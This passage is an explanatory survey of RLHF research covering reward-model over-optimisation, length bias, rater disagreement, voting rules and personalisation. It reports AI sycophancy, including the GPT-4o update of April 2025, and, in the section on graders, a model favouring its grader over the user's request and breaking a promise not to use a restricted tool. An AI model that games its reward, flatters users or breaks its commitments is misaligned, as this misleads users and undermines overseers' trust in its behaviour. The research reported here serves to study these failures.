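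So the model learned from paid strangers' guesses about what users wanted, made under rules set by OpenAI. For a request to summarise an article, those guesses are probably close to what the user wanted. They are less likely to be close for a joke or a message to a friend, where a good answer depends on who will read it. To save money, OpenAI had only one rater judge most of the comparisons, so it usually couldn't tell from the data whether another rater would have chosen differently.

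## What goes wrong when a model is trained too hard against its reward model?

Training against a reward model teaches a model to give more of the answers that the reward model scores highest, including some that it scores highly by mistake. Early in training, most of the rise in score reflects a real gain in quality. Later the score keeps rising while quality levels off and then falls. This is called over-optimisation, and it is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

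Tracking the fall in quality with human raters would take a huge number of judgements, because the differences are small and each stage of training must be judged separately. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this by using a model instead of human raters.

### A model in place of the raters

Gao and colleagues treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels and called them proxies. They then optimised a chatbot against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO without a KL penalty, and scored the results with the gold model.

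The proxies' scores went on rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one, these formulas fit the gain in gold score:

- Best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are numbers fitted to the results for each method and proxy (this β is not the KL penalty's β). Roughly, α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it later.

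For best-of-n, the divergence follows directly from the number of samples. It is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so for best-of-16 it is ln 16 − 15/16 ≈ 1.84, and d is about 1.35. The table shows what the formula gives for the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2:

| Samples | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
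| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The peak is at d = α / 2β, which is 2.5 here, or about 1,400 samples. Sixteen samples already give about four fifths of the largest possible gain, and going from 1,000 to 60,000 makes the answers worse. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, then tested it successfully on 60,000.

Reinforcement learning moves the policy much further than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a KL divergence that is excessive for best-of-n may be modest for PPO. The two methods looked much more alike when compared at equal proxy scores, though PPO reached a somewhat higher peak.

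### Why quality falls

Random errors in the scores explain part of the problem. Suppose a reward model's errors vary as much as the true quality of the jokes it scores, and both follow a bell curve. A joke that scores 2 points above average will then be only 1 point better than average, on average, because jokes with high scores tend to have errors that raised their scores. Random errors alone would only slow the improvement, since a higher score would still mean a better joke on average.

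Gao and colleagues think quality falls mainly because the policy writes answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better. The policy is then trained to write answers longer than any that raters compared, and at those lengths the rule no longer holds.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so quality fell less. More comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Training a proxy on four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, whereas going over the same comparisons four times made no difference. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better. The gold scores of both policies peaked at almost the same distance from their starting points.

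The main weakness of the experiment is that it uses a gold model in place of human raters, so it can't capture the raters' errors, such as mistaking a hand in front of an object for a grasp. Some evidence from people shows the same pattern. Stiennon's team got pathological summaries when they optimised too hard, and the AlpacaFarm project found that people's preference for a model's answers dropped after the reward passed a certain level.

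### What later work confirmed and revised

DPO also over-optimises, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026). The best gain they could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and they trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons.

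That is very slow growth. If the gain were strictly proportional to this quantity, 500 times as many comparisons would raise the gain by only about 40%. The theory also implies that the KL divergence worth allowing grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling the data justifies only about 0.7 more.

The rule still fitted well after the team added noise that reversed about a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, though, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written, rather than training a policy, and they used no human labels.

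### Longer answers

The best-documented feature that policies exploit is length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three datasets: WebGPT, which has human comparisons of answers to general questions; Stack, which has technical answers ranked by upvotes; and RLCD, which has conversations with automatically generated preferences. To separate the effect of length from other effects on reward, they grouped answers by length into bands 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward rose within each band.

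| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over starting model, normal reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| How often the longer answer was preferred in the data | 56% | 60% | 63% |
| Correlation of reward model's score with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

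A reward based only on how close an answer came to a target length did about as well as a reward model trained on preferences. AI judges decided the win rates, and they may favour long answers, but they didn't simply reward length. The longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of the time on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD. Training for length under a KL penalty seems to have produced more descriptive answers, perhaps because the penalty discouraged repetitive padding.

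WebGPT's raters preferred the longer answer only slightly more often than chance, yet the reward model's scores followed length closely. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models could learn little from most comparisons, and that the comparisons they learned easily were mostly those where the longer answer had won. So a weak tendency in the raters' choices can become a strong one in the reward model. This is worrying for humour, because what makes one joke funnier than another is probably much harder to learn than how long a joke is.

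### Correcting for length

One fix is to balance the data so that the longer answer wins and loses equally often. This worked well on Stack, where answers after training averaged 148 tokens and judges preferred them to those from standard PPO 57% of the time. On WebGPT, balancing cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, hardly better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation with length barely changed.

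Newer methods can control length without an obvious loss of quality. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary GRPO doubled the average answer length of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A version that rescales the rewards kept it at 1,178, while the model's score on an automatic chat benchmark rose from 77.2 to 92.8. Removing the preference for long answers from the reward model itself is harder. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.468 between score and length for its corrected reward model, the lowest of the methods it compared. Some correlation is legitimate, since a longer answer may contain more useful information.

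Fixing length can also make something else worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with GRPO against an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model and subtracted a penalty for each token. With the strongest penalty:

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
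| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Training without the length penalty left confidence and accuracy where they had started, so the penalty caused the damage. This is probably because removing qualifications shortens an answer and can also raise its score, since reward models tend to favour confident answers. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer who checked only that test and the answer length would have thought the fix had worked.

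Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in reward models. None reported enough to show that it had removed a bias without creating another. The reviewers recommend running the corrected reward model against at least two chatbots and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy in their answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that a length correction for DPO didn't fix over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

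### Telling users what they want to hear

Sycophancy may be harder to correct than length because no program can count it, and agreeing with a user is often right. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised a poem or an argument more if the user claimed to have written it. They often abandoned correct answers when the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. If the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

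Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data to see whether human choices encourage sycophancy. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. A simple statistical model predicted the raters' choices from these labels with 71.3% accuracy, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. But no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

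The team then optimised answers against the reward model used to train Claude 2, which increased some kinds of sycophancy and decreased others. The same reward model selected more truthful answers when its input included a request from the user for the truth, so without that request it sometimes passed over more truthful answers.

*From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), weakens the simplest explanation, that raters just like being agreed with. The study used an AI judge to classify what users claimed and how far each answer agreed. In Anthropic's data, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points for votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by people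 in five countries. Many of the larger gaps were for true claims, where agreeing was appropriate.

Invalid moral or interpersonal claims were an important exception. When a user made one, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. So the pressure towards sycophancy depends a great deal on who is judging and what they are asked to judge.

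Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even appropriate agreement could cause trouble, because a reward model may learn from it that agreement is good in general. The length results make this plausible, since a small bias in that data also became a strong one in the reward model. Sycophancy has other sources too. Adding a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points on average across 14 models, with no further training. Other researchers have found that training a model to be warm can make it less accurate and more sycophantic.

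Another danger besides flattery is that training can make wrong answers more convincing to raters, as Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

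The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an extra reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably added to the problem, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI's account includes no experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

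Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who try out each model by talking to it, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the test and trial results and released the model.

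By Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. In its first public explanation, quoted on its community forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

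The user trial was a weak check on this failure because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback OpenAI had just added to the reward. If users approve of flattery, a model trained on their approval will look good in a test that counts approval. The expert testers used a different standard, though they couldn't express it as a number. OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy before each release and block a release over personality or behaviour problems, even when the user trials look good.

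### Do the general remedies work?

The KL penalty is the standard protection. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, it worked like stopping training early. At any distance from the starting policy, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. The penalty could therefore keep a policy from going past the peak gold score, but it didn't raise that peak. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

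When Singhal and colleagues tripled the KL penalty, answers on WebGPT shrank from 230 tokens to 120, but those on RLCD stayed about the same length. On all three datasets, the AI judges preferred standard PPO's answers 55% to 57% of the time.

Developers can also train an ensemble, a group of reward models whose scores they combine, in the hope that the models will make different mistakes. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) summarises earlier work by Eisenstein and others, who found that ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward models but don't eliminate it, because the models often make the same mistakes. For example, if raters tend to prefer long answers, every reward model trained on their choices is likely to favour long answers too.

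Fresh comparisons of the current policy's answers address the cause more directly. Gao and colleagues calculated from their fitted curve that splitting the same total distance into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add β × d × log k to the final gold score. The second round would add almost seven times as much as the tenth. They didn't test this prediction. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, repeats the conclusion that retraining slows over-optimisation with diminishing returns. The better evidence is that raters preferred Anthropic's weekly retrained models even when the datasets were the same size, although that comparison didn't measure over-optimisation.

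Improving the reward model is the remedy with the clearest support. In the gold-model experiments, larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak gold-model score, whereas the KL penalty only limited how far training went. None of these remedies helps much if the raters consistently prefer the wrong thing, because new comparisons from the same raters would repeat the error.

### When a model works out what its grader wants

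All the failures above can happen without the policy knowing that a reward model exists. But a sufficiently capable model might work out what its grader rewards and aim for that, even against the wishes of its users or developers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. In one of its examples, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even ones. The model reasoned that it should please the grader and answered 4.

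Such examples are hard to interpret, because a model may suspect it is being tested or act on beliefs it never writes down. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed the model's beliefs through training. They fine-tuned one copy on thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals describing a grader that rewards one coding style and users who prefer the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. If both copies follow the grader's supposed preference, a wish to please users can't explain their behaviour.

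The team applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones, while their response to other authorities changed little. The researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't finish its task without it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the rates at which it broke the promise:

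| What the documents said the grader rewards | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the other version when it expected honesty to be rewarded, but far less honest when it expected the opposite. A developer who tested it only under a grader that rewards honesty would have seen a clear improvement.

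To check the method, the team measured a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on its tasks. This version shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

These experiments used coding tasks and an automated code grader, so they don't establish that training on human preferences has the same effect. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a chat model trained with RLHF might be most sensitive to what is rewarded in conversation, but they didn't test this. Gao and colleagues warned in 2022 that their curves might no longer hold once models could deliberately manipulate a reward model, because the models they studied were too weak to do so. Reward-seeking would also be difficult to train away, because a model that pursues its grader's approval can behave exactly like one that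 pursues good results, as long as the grader rewards good work.

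## What happens when raters disagree?

A standard reward model gives an answer the same score regardless of who is asking. Raters at OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about roughly a quarter to a third of the pairs of answers they judged. Whether a single score can adequately represent their judgements depends on why they disagreed.

### Mistakes, ambiguous prompts and taste

When a rater overlooks a false statement, collecting more verdicts will usually correct the mistake. If a prompt has two sensible readings, raters may be judging two different tasks, and the best answer may be to ask the user which one they meant. But raters can also understand a prompt in the same way and prefer different things. In that case, more verdicts only give a more precise estimate of how many raters prefer each answer.

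Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, estimated how common each cause is from two datasets in which several people had judged every pair. Raters disagreed about which answer was better, with at least one of them feeling strongly, in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in Nvidia's HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these pairs and noted what seemed to have divided the raters. A pair could have more than one cause:

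| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Layout | 20% | 32% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

One ambiguous prompt told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one answer the model described itself as robust and scalable, and in the other it behaved like a command line waiting for input. Raters' tastes differed on two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky".

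These figures probably overstate how much disagreement comes from taste, because the researchers inferred the causes from the answers without asking the raters. A careless click leaves no trace in the text, and almost any two answers differ in length or layout, so carelessness can be mistaken for a difference in taste.

If a rating reflects someone's taste, they should give a similar one when they see the same exchange again. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* examines 44 cases in which the same person gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. In 25 of them, the exchange offered hardly anything to have a preference about. For example, one person saw "Hello" answered with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. In 14 others, the person may have weighed different considerations each time. One such case was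 a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, which was scored 87 and then 54. All 44 cases were chosen for being inconsistent, so they don't show how often raters contradict themselves.

The same paper points out that raters sometimes disagree because they interpret the question differently. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, both can be consistent and still disagree. Clearer instructions might resolve this kind of disagreement.

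The way raters read may help identify disagreements that reflect only indecision. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), raters who went back and forth between the two answers at least twice disagreed with others more often.

### One score for two audiences

Suppose 60% of raters prefer a slapstick joke and 40% prefer a dry one. The best-fitting reward model scores the slapstick joke higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41. Reinforcement learning with a small β then magnifies this small lead. If the language model starts out equally likely to tell either joke, ideal training changes the odds from 1:1 to exp(0.41 / β):1. With β = 0.1, the odds are about 58:1, and the model tells the slapstick joke about 98% of the time. The 40% who prefer the dry joke almost never get it, even though the reward model matches the raters' split exactly.

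Reward models can fail to reflect disagreement between raters. Many projects store only the majority's choice, so a 60% majority is recorded as if it were unanimous. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models favoured one response about as strongly when raters disagreed as when they agreed, even after training on every individual verdict. Using the size of the score gap to tell the two kinds of pair apart was slightly worse than guessing.

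The comparisons also don't record how strongly people feel. Suppose the majority would give the slapstick joke 6 out of 10 and the dry one 5, while the minority would give slapstick 1 and the dry joke 9. The dry joke then has the higher average, 6.6 to 4.0, but slapstick still wins the comparisons by 60 to 40.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that no method can always recover even the order of such averages from comparisons alone, however many there are. They imagine a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom are well off. Most would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students, so the chatbot learns not to mention the grants. That slightly improves the answers for most users but badly hurts the few who need the money. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that giving extra weight to strong feelings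 can be dangerous too, because it favours whoever has the most extreme preferences.

### Consistent raters, inconsistent group

With three jokes, the group may not have a favourite at all:

| | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | A | B | C |
| Rater 2 | B | C | A |
| Rater 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each rater is individually consistent, but no single scale can put A above B, B above C and C above A, so the fitted scores come out equal.

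Majority preferences can form a cycle, in which most raters prefer joke A to B, B to C, and C to A. If three people each rank three jokes at random, the chance of a cycle is 1 in 18. The chance rises with the number of answers, and the formula in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) implies that it is at least 44% for 30 answers. Shared tastes make cycles rarer among real raters, but a language model can write far more than 30 answers, which makes cycles more likely.

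### The voting rule inside the loss

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when raters differ in ways the data don't record, a Bradley–Terry model trained on their pooled comparisons ranks answers by a voting rule called Borda count. In their version, an answer's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another answer.

Suppose we add a pun to the slapstick and dry jokes, and 60% of raters rank them slapstick, pun, dry, while the other 40% rank them pun, dry, slapstick.

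| | Preferred to slapstick | Preferred to pun | Preferred to dry | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slapstick | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Pun | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| Dry | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

The pun gets the highest score, although 60% of raters prefer the slapstick joke to it. With β = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the trained model tells the pun about 95% of the time.

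That may be a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks the pun last and 40% rank the slapstick joke last. But the result depends on including the dry joke, which nobody ranks first. Without it, slapstick beats the pun by 60 to 40. So the winner can change depending on which other answers are in the dataset.

Raters can also gain by lying. If the 60% pretend to like the pun least, its Borda count falls to 40% and the slapstick joke wins. Paid raters have little reason to lie, but users who want to change how a chatbot behaves might do so.

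The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. A real network has to compute its scores from the text, which can make its rankings worse. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) shows that a simple linear reward model can break even the rule that if every rater prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer should score higher. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers a training method that breaks such rules less often, including on real data with cycles, but making it efficient for large numbers of answers is still an open problem.

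### Predicting a spread of scores

One approach is to keep pooling the comparisons but train the reward model to predict how much people will disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to give each answer a range of possible scores. They used Anthropic's data, in which raters judged some comparisons on helpfulness and others on harmlessness, without indicating to the models which was which.

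They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. A model that used the low end of each answer's range of scores did so 13% of the time, and was only slightly less accurate about helpfulness (66%, compared with 68%).

Zhang, Wang and colleagues improved on this design by training on every rater's verdict and its strength. Their models predicted preferences about as well as ordinary ones and were better at identifying pairs that raters disagreed on. They scored 0.62 at this second task on MultiPref and up to 0.65 on HelpSteer2, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Those scores are high enough to help remove divisive pairs from a dataset, but the signal is still weak. The chatbot also can't learn from a wide range which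 users would like the dry joke.

### Choosing a different voting rule

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) argues that developers should draw on voting theory when deciding who gives feedback and how to combine it. Developers can't avoid the question, because every method of training on preferences contains some collective decision rule, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out.

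Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, propose a rule that gives each answer a probability, chosen so that, on average, no other answer or mixture of answers would win a majority against them. For the three-rater cycle, the rule gives each joke a probability of one third. With the slapstick joke, the pun and the dry joke, it always picks the slapstick joke, which beats each of the others. Removing the dry joke doesn't change that result.

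Some training methods, known as Nash learning from human feedback, approximate this rule. They use the probability that one answer beats another instead of a score for each answer. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes a precise sense in which the rule is the best available when comparisons are anonymous.

Maximal lotteries solve the problems of cycles and irrelevant jokes, but they don't help the 40% who don't prefer slapstick. With only two jokes, any rule that follows the majority will always choose slapstick. Serving both groups requires knowing which group the user belongs to.

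### Recording who chose

Anthropic's public dataset doesn't record which rater made which choice, so nobody can use it to learn individual raters' tastes. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links every rating to one of 1,500 people and includes a detailed profile of each. Community Alignment, which Meta released in 2025, has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people. At least ten people judged the same answers for 2,582 of its prompts, so researchers can see how raters split on each one.

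Recording raters' names isn't enough to show how they disagree if the answers they compare are all alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced Community Alignment, gives the example of someone who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people want comfort that draws on their faith, and others want a secular answer. If the chatbot writes only secular answers, the comparisons can't show this difference.

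A study that surveyed 15,000 people found that the English answers of 21 language models matched only 41% of people's preferences on two broad dimensions of values. Only about 15% of sets of four answers included one that expressed traditional values. Asking a model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%.

Training on the ordinary sets barely moved a model towards any chosen set of values. After training on the varied sets, the model usually beat its original version 70% to 90% of the time. An AI judge made the choices in both training and testing, so these figures show what a model can learn from the data, but not whether people liked the results. The same problem probably affects humour, because someone who likes dry jokes can't show it when a chatbot offers four puns.

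### What personalisation has gained

The best test with real people so far is *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which invited 530 of the PRISM participants back after two years to talk to four models without knowing which was which. Except for some of the prompted versions, all were based on the same small Llama model. One learned a separate set of numbers for each person from their earlier ratings and placed those numbers before the prompt. Another was trained on everyone's ratings together.

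| Model | Favourite after one reply | Rating compared with the unmodified model (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned to the individual | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Tuned on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Unmodified | 22.0% | – |
| Given a description of the user | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the improvement came from training on a diverse group of people. Tailoring the model to the individual added only about 1.5 points out of 100. Both tuned models did better partly because their replies were longer, though the individually tailored one kept a lead after a correction for length. Giving the model a description of the user worked badly, largely because it led to shorter replies.

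The gain from tailoring may be small partly because the model had little data on each person. Zhang, Milli and colleagues counted a median of 19 comparisons per PRISM participant.

Much of the earlier research used language models to simulate users. Kirk and colleagues tried this too, giving GPT-4o each participant's profile and conversations. It identified the person's favourite model 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing and 69% for the person's own ratings. The simulated users got the overall ranking nearly right, so they may be adequate for comparing models, but they are poor evidence about individual taste.

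Reward models have similar trouble judging what individuals want. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of competent answers in which only one covers what a particular user cared about. The best general model, given no information about the user, chose the right answer at most 76% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so some of these personal wishes must be fairly common.

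Methods designed for personalisation scored between 49% and 68%. Several beat the 58% to 61% scored by a plain Bradley–Terry model built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama. But the test had only one question per user, and Ma and colleagues had to adapt methods that normally learn from several, so these scores may understate how well the methods work.

### Flattery and division

A model that learns what one person likes may learn to flatter that person. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, an AI grader scored the tuned models about half a point higher for sycophancy on a ten-point scale, and people gave higher ratings to more sycophantic conversations. However, the half-point difference is for the individual and pooled versions combined, so it is better evidence about preference training in general than about personalisation.

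The evidence against putting a user's profile in the prompt is more direct. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that inappropriate agreement rose when the prompt included the user's own profile, while somebody else's profile made little difference. The increase ranged from 0.3 percentage points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, so developers can evidently limit it.

Personalisation might also reinforce polarisation. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) warns of this risk when models explain politics only through a user's existing worldview. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) describes how a model that hasn't been told the user's opinion can infer a political stance from an identity label and then shift towards it. This evidence is about what models write, and it doesn't establish that users' views move further apart as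 a result.

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. Some used a version that had access to their earlier conversations or survey answers, and the others used one that had no information about them. How close people felt to the chatbot and how useful they found it changed mainly with repeated use, whichever version they had, but personalisation did affect how they shared information and sought advice. Five days of relationship advice is too short and too narrow a test to settle whether personalised chatbots divide people politically.

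## Why do humour, taste and tone resist being written down?

A roomful of people may laugh at the same joke, but few of them could write down a rule for making another one. Lambert describes people's preferences as often "inexpressible". Philosophers and psychologists have long disagreed about why. Some think that no complete rule for good taste could exist, while others think that people follow rules they can't report. The difference matters for training because a model might learn an unstated rule from enough examples.

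### Good critics and missing rules

David Hume's essay *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) starts from two beliefs that most people hold at once. One is that arguing about taste is pointless, because beauty is a feeling in the person and not a property of the object. The other is that some judgements of taste are plainly absurd. Hume says that ranking the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton would seem as wrong as calling a molehill as high as the peak of Tenerife.

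Hume borrows a story from *Don Quixote* to reconcile the two. Two men known for judging wine taste the same barrel. Both call the wine good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. The onlookers laugh at both until somebody empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong. Hume concludes that the standard of taste is the joint verdict of critics with good sense and fine perception who have practised, compared many works and cleared their minds of prejudice.

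An old objection to Hume's standard is that it is circular, since we seem to need to know which works are good before we can tell who the good critics are. Hume replies that whether someone is practised or prejudiced is a question of fact, which people can argue about like any other. This reply helps less with fine perception, because most works of art offer no independent check on what a critic claims to perceive. OpenAI had the same difficulty choosing raters for InstructGPT, and selected people who agreed with its own researchers.

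Hume also accepted that good critics will differ by temperament and by the customs of their time and country. He suggested that a reader's favourite author may be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty. But he thought art has general rules, which people discover by observing what has pleased readers in many places and periods. In his essay, he wrote more about whose judgement to trust than about why the rules are so hard to write.

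In *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959), Frank Sibley separates features that anyone with normal eyes and ears can notice, such as a curved line or a pale colour, from qualities that take taste to perceive, such as grace or delicacy. A vase is delicate because of its ordinary features, perhaps its thin walls and pale glaze. But no list of such features guarantees delicacy, because another vase could have them all and look insipid.

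Ordinary features can rule a quality out, however. A painting entirely in pale pastels can't be garish. Jokes seem to work the same way. "Short, about something familiar, with a surprise at the end" describes plenty of good jokes and far more bad ones. But we can safely predict that a joke will fail if the listener doesn't speak the language.

Sibley denied that features can guarantee grace, but he accepted that some features usually go with it. These tendencies are enough for a reward model to do better than chance. But a policy trained hard on the usual signs of delicate writing is rewarded for producing insipid writing that shows them, a problem that also arose with length.

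### A joke told twice, and a reply to someone in a panic

A colleague might laugh at the joke "My printer can smell a deadline" on Monday, then hear it again on Tuesday and not laugh. Any rule based only on the words must give both tellings the same score. A developer can fix part of this by including the earlier conversation in the reward model's input and adding a rule against repetition. But comedians often bring back an earlier joke on purpose and get a bigger laugh the second time, so the rule needs an exception, and somebody has to judge when the exception applies.

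The audience matters as much. A child who has never used a printer won't get the joke, and somebody who has just lost a job over a missed deadline may find it cruel. A paid rater comparing two jokes on a web page has no deadline and may have forty more pairs to judge, so they may react differently again.

Tone raises the same problem. Suppose someone writes that they are panicking because their presentation is in an hour and the slides are a mess. A blunt reply might be: "Cut it to five slides, put your conclusion first and rehearse the opening twice." A warm one might be: "That's a horrible feeling, but an hour is enough. Pick the five slides you really need, and then we'll work on your opening."

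The difference between these replies is easy to describe. *From Weights to Words* (2026), a paper on expressing in plain language what a preference model has inferred, uses scales that fit them well. Both replies are actionable, the blunt one is more concise, and the warm one is nearer the "emotionally engaging" end of a scale that starts at "detached". According to the paper, people who value logic and efficiency might like the detached end, and people who value connection and support might like the emotionally engaging end.

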